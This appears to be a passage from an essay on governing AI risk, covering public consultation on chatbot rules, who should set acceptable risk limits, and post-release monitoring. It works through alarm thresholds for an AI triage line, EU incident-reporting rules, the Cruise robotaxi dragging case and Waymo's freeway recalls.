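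The top concern was relying too much on something people don't understand, followed by a demand for enough regulation. The least popular idea was to drop regulations and let the technology "run wild". People cared more about good oversight than about any single danger, which fits the later polls in which most Americans wanted independent safety standards. Six participants then discussed their concerns with OpenAI, which had promised to consider the results and respond.

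OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to work it was already doing. It didn't promise to change a release decision or adopt a risk limit. The exercise couldn't have produced such a limit, because nobody asked how likely a harm could be before it became unacceptable. The organisers had also removed statements they couldn't act on, including one that humankind shouldn't be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". Removing them made sense for an exercise meant to suggest new tests, but it left no way to vote against the technology.

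Later exercises had clearer effects. In another 2023 project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. In 2025, OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people in several countries with its rules for how its models should behave, and changed some of the rules. These projects gave the public some influence over what a model says to its users, but gave people who might suffer from its misuse no say in whether to release it.

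The EU code lists surveys and community consultations among the methods a developer may use to study a risk. It also requires developers to state whether outsiders influence the decision to proceed, but a developer can comply by stating that outsiders have no influence.

### Company judgement and public authority

The argument for leaving the decision to companies is that they can act faster and know more than governments. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and few legislatures could revise a law that often. Company researchers also have access that outsiders lack. After the test incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records for similar cases, which no regulator could have done without its help. A regulator with less expertise might ban something harmless or require a safeguard that attackers had already learned to defeat.

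But a company that can revise its limit in a month can also relax it that quickly when a valuable model is about to exceed it. The people deciding also have an interest in releasing the model, since the company earns money from it while outsiders bear much of the risk. Inside knowledge doesn't guarantee that a company will notice or understand a problem either. Anthropic didn't discover the first incident, from January, until August, and its first explanation of the others was wrong. It has since sensibly agreed to give METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation, but it could have declined.

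Governments have a better claim than developers to act for people who can't consent individually. Citizens can vote out a government that sets the risk limit badly. A government can also bind every developer in its territory, which would weaken the argument that one company's caution achieves nothing. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. Anthropic comes close to agreeing in its own policy, where it concludes that third parties should probably decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

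I think a public authority should set the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm, after asking a panel of citizens which harms matter most to them and what benefits could justify a risk. Developers should propose the capability thresholds and supply the evidence, because they know the models best. Independent evaluators should check the thresholds and the evidence, with access to what governments know about attackers. As long as risk estimates can be wrong by a factor of 27, the authority shouldn't approve or reject a model on the estimate alone. It could still require more tests or a restricted release whenever the plausible range extends above the limit.

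This would still leave many of the affected people without a vote. A regulator in Brussels or California doesn't answer to patients in Kenya, even though their hospital is just as exposed to an attack over the internet. Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing on common limits. Until they do, a regulator could at least count harm abroad as much as harm at home.

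## Watching the system after release and deciding when to withdraw it

The health line's managers approved one version of the AI system, for native speakers' calls, with nurses listening again to the uncertain ones. Their evidence comes from one period and becomes weaker as conditions change. The supplier will update the model, and an update can change its behaviour within days, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. A system's uses also tend to expand. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on ordinary streets, but the cars also began to carry passengers on freeways, where that comparison doesn't apply.

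People's behaviour and opinions change too. Nurses who have checked hundreds of harmless calls may listen less carefully. Callers who told a survey that they accepted the system may change their minds after a newspaper reports a death. Even a change that managers would consider too small to matter, such as a new district or a shorter greeting, can alter who calls and what they say.

### What to record

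The managers need records of both reliability and acceptance, and every measure has a way of looking good for the wrong reason.

| What to record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | Whether the system still performs as it did in the test | Nobody reports a miss that nobody has discovered |
| Near misses (a nurse catches the system's mistake) | Faults that haven't hurt anyone yet | The count also falls when nurses stop checking |
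| Results for each language group | Harm that the total hides | A small group produces too few cases for a trend |
| Complaints | Problems that nobody thought to measure | Callers may not know that the advice was wrong |
| Requests for a nurse | Loss of confidence in the system | A low figure may mean that the option is hard to find |
| Workarounds, such as nurses re-sorting calls by hand | Faults that staff have learned to live with | Staff hide them if they expect a reprimand |
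| Repeat surveys | Changes in opinion | People who have given up on the line may no longer be in the sample |

A rise in reports can be a good sign, because it may mean that staff are reporting more of the mistakes they notice. Suppose nurses report 2 of every 10 mistakes they notice. If managers promise not to punish anyone for reporting, and nurses then report 6 of every 10, the number of reports triples although the system hasn't changed.

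### An alarm for the health line

Missed emergencies can be hard to find because a caller whom the system sends to a routine appointment may be in hospital the next day without anyone connecting the two events. To find them, the managers could match every call sorted as routine with hospital admissions and deaths over the following three days. A doctor who doesn't know whether the system or a nurse sorted the call would then judge whether it was an emergency at the time of the call. Matching will overlook people who recovered at home or went to a hospital elsewhere, and the managers need a legal basis for linking the records.

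In its narrowed use, the system should miss about 40 emergencies a year, or 10 a quarter, including any that a nurse catches afterwards. If misses are independent, the quarterly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The probability of exactly k misses is

P(k) = e⁻¹⁰ × 10ᵏ ÷ k!

Adding up these probabilities shows how often an alarm set at each level would go off by chance. Repeating the calculation with 20 instead of 10 shows how often it would catch a doubled miss rate.

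| Alarm goes off at | False alarms (share of quarters) | Doubling caught within a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or more | 21% | 96% |
| 16 or more | 5% | 84% |
| 18 or more | 1% | 70% |

Over six years, an alarm set at 13 would go off falsely about five times and one set at 16 about once. If the managers handed all calls back to the nurses for a month after each alarm, the nurses would miss about four more emergencies that month than the system would have. The lower level would therefore lead to about 16 additional misses over six years. It would also let the managers notice a real doubling slightly sooner, preventing one or two misses each time. An alarm level of 16 is therefore better unless doublings are very common.

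An alarm should lead to an investigation before a pause. Even if the system missed emergencies at twice the expected rate, it would miss 20 a quarter, while nurses would miss 22 or 23 among the same callers. The count alone justifies a pause only when it reaches about 23, which would almost never happen by chance if the true average were still 10. But if the investigators find a specific fault, such as the system missing every caller who describes a stroke in a certain way, the managers should send those calls to nurses the same day.

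The alarm depends heavily on the matching. If the line finds only half of the misses, a doubling will look like 10 misses instead of 20, and an alarm at 16 will catch it in only 5% of quarters. Even if the managers lowered the level to 9 or 10, as they would have to, they would catch a doubling in only 54% to 67% of quarters. If 30% of native speakers opt out and choose a nurse, the expected count falls to 7 and the alarm level should fall to 12. Clustering would instead cause more false alarms. If counts varied twice as much as independent events would, an alarm at 16 would go off falsely in 11% of quarters.

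The plan's estimate for callers who aren't native speakers is about two misses a year, from calls that reach the system by mistake. That is too few for any alarm level to work, so someone should investigate each miss.

A quarterly count is also slow. The managers could replay the recorded emergencies from the original test after every update, and once a week in between, to see whether any verdicts have changed. They should test the monitoring as well. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a debris-catching robot arm whose developers deliberately introduced faults to see whether their monitoring software would detect them. The health line could similarly add a few invented hospital admissions to the records and check that the matching finds them.

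### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on their systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Providers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The deadline falls to 10 days if someone has died and to two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Organisations that use such a system must also monitor it, and must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. For a health line in the EU, these duties should start to apply in December 2027.

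Incident reports can make a good system look bad. If one miss in ten is fatal, the health line's system would lead to about four reportable deaths a year. The nurses' misses among the same callers led to about nine, but the Act doesn't require anyone to report those. The managers should therefore match the nurses' calls to hospital records as well, and publish both figures.

Britain's law on self-driving cars sets up a regulator that can monitor safety data and enforce the rules for cars already in use, and a separate body to investigate incidents. The Department for Transport suggests that the regulator might use the new safety principles when deciding whether to investigate a crash or impose a sanction. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect files a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict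 or suspend a company's permit. Both agencies have used these powers on driverless taxis.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had a poor relationship with San Francisco before the crash that ended its service there. Its cars had held up traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. In August 2023, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, regulators told the company to halve its fleet, according to a press report listed in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

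*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs a crash on 2 October. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked too late, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, the car set off again. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and it was designed to pull over for safety after one. It dragged her about 20 feet without waiting for remote staff to look at the scene. Investigators found no failed hardware or software, so a check for broken parts would not have revealed the danger.

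When Cruise briefed officials the next day, more than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to a law firm's review that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. Its representatives planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", so they didn't mention the dragging to the DMV or NHTSA unprompted. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. NHTSA received the full video within hours, and the city's police and fire departments discussed the dragging with Cruise. Journalists saw only a version that stopped before the Cruise car hit her.

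The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. It accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging, which it said it had learned about from another agency. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the review found no intent to deceive. The review blamed bad judgement, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a fixation on correcting reports that the Cruise car had caused the first collision. But Cruise and General Motors commissioned the review, and the lawyers didn't interview the regulators and couldn't establish which video the DMV had seen.

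Cruise shut down its public service, dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce. The Justice Department and other authorities investigated (Fortune, 2024). The crash revealed a serious fault, so the DMV might have suspended the permit even if Cruise had briefed it frankly. But a regulator that depends on a company's account of a crash can't supervise the company if the account leaves out the worst part. Teoh and colleagues think the crash damaged public trust, but no survey measured by how much.

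### Waymo's freeway recalls

Waymo issued recalls in 2026 after its cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. Nobody was hurt in these incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, gives the dates up to June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
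|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars enter construction zones in Phoenix six times, and Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its procedures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco, and Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
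| 1 October to 9 November | Cars are involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| Late November | Waymo recalls 4,488 vehicles, without a final fix |

Waymo can carry out a recall without bringing its cars back to a garage, because it owns them and can change their software remotely or stop sending them onto freeways.

Waymo responded quickly at first, before anyone was hurt. A monitor that counted only crashes would have recorded nothing. But the June fix didn't solve the problem. Waymo's filing describes what the new software does but gives no test results. Cars had entered construction zones on three days in a 38-day period. To show with 95% confidence that such days had become rarer, Waymo would have needed about 38 days of similar freeway driving without an incident. It began resuming service nine days after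 the first updates. It may have had good evidence from simulations, but only if they included the situations that confuse the cars.

The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing the construction zones and a car that had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still be dangerous to road workers, so this finding is consistent with Waymo's record of 95% fewer serious crashes. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", but that is hard to accept after 24 reported incidents since April.

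Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways nationwide but kept its service on ordinary streets. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. So the regulator no longer trusts the company's fixes on freeways, but it has not restricted the rest of the service. Cruise, by contrast, lost its whole driverless permit. Nobody has yet published a survey that isolates the effect on the public.

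In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again too early. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the violations continued after this fix and that NHTSA was investigating the recall itself by November 2026.

### Why organisations ignore warnings

Both companies had information that should have worried them earlier. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is typical of disasters, including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. People inside the organisation usually knew about the danger, but schedules, profits or a dislike of bad news kept them from acting. Before Challenger's launch, engineers had repeatedly warned about cold weather, but managers had come to treat signs of damage as normal because earlier flights had survived.

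Silicon Valley Bank is a closer parallel for the health line. Its risk staff found that a rise in interest rates could hurt the bank badly and responded by changing the assumptions in their model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. The health line's managers could make the same mistake after a bad quarter by raising the expected number of misses to 15. The alarm level would rise to 22, and the chance of catching a doubling of the original rate would fall from 84% to 36%. Managers should therefore need an outside reviewer's agreement to change the expected number.

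Kroll and colleagues also doubt that permission to raise concerns is enough. They think the organisation needs to agree in advance that certain concerns will stop the work. Large internet companies do something similar when they delay new features after a service exceeds its permitted downtime.

A weakness of this evidence is that it comes from looking back at disasters for warnings. Many organisations with rushed staff and ignored memos never have a disaster, so the cases can't show how much a better culture reduces the risk. An agreed stopping rule is still worth having, because it takes little effort to set up and the people who must apply it will be under pressure not to.

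### A plan for pausing, restoring and ending the service

The managers should publish the plan before the launch and name the person on duty who can pause the system at any hour without asking the supplier. That person should send the affected calls to nurses if:

- investigators find a fault that will cause more misses
- the line finds 23 or more misses in a quarter
- the supplier changes the model without notice
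- callers can't reach a nurse when they ask for one
- the matching with hospital records stops working, so nobody can count the misses.

The line can pause the system only if it has enough nurses to take the extra calls. The system sorts about 180,000 calls a year, so a full pause would give the nurses almost 500 more calls a day. If the line has let too many nurses go, callers will be left waiting. To prevent this, it could keep some of those nurses on follow-up calls, which can be postponed during a pause, and arrange for neighbouring lines to help.

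Within a day of a pause, the managers should tell the regulator, the hospitals and the public what they know, starting with the facts that look worst for the line. They should state these facts explicitly rather than rely on anyone to notice them in a recording. They should also contact the callers the fault may have affected, since some may still need treatment.

Before restoring the service, the managers need to know what caused the failure and have a fix that passes both the original test and a new test made up of calls like those that failed. The outside reviewer should approve the return, and the system should take a tenth of the calls at first. During this stage, the managers should review every miss and continue the weekly replays.

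The managers should carry out a fresh assessment, including a new survey and another meeting of the citizens' panel, for changes such as a new model, a new group of callers, a system that gives advice as well as sorting calls, or any cut in access to nurses. They should also repeat the assessment every two years, because small changes add up.

They should end the service if two fixes for the same fault fail, if the system misses more emergencies over a year than nurses would, or if the panel withdraws its support for reasons that no redesign can address. They should also end it if better training or tools enable nurses to do the job equally well, because callers would then bear the system's particular risks without any benefit in return. After closing it, they should keep the recordings and test results long enough for anyone harmed to find out what happened.
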